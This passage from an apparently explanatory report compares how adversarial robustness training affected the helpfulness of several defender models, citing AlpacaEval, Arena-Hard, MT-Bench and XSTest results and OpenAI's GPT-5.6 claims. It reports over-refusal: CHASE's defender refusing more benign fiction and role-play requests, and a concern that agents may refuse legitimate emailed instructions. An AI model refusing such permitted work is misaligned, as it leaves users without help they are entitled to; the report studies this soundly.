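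AdvGame shows no such general decline. Its Llama model improved from 29.9% to 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 33.6 to 41.0 on Arena-Hard. Its Qwen model lost about two points on AlpacaEval 2 and gained about six on Arena-Hard. MAGIC left the conversation scores of the Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models almost unchanged but lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 38.1% to 31.0%.

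CHASE shows that easy tests can miss a loss of helpfulness. Its defender refused none of 100 ordinary benign instructions, but its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 7.42 to 5.50. It also refused more of XSTest's benign requests, especially those involving fiction or role-play, which many of its training attacks also used.

OpenAI's public account of GPT-5.6 is less specific. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI tested for over-refusal and found that normal capabilities remained intact while robustness improved. This is plausible because defenders in GPT-Red's training had to complete the user's task as well as resist the attack to earn rewards. But such a general statement doesn't rule out a loss of helpfulness on harmless inputs that resemble attacks, where the academic models lost most. For an agent, such an input might be an email containing instructions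 that the user wants it to follow.
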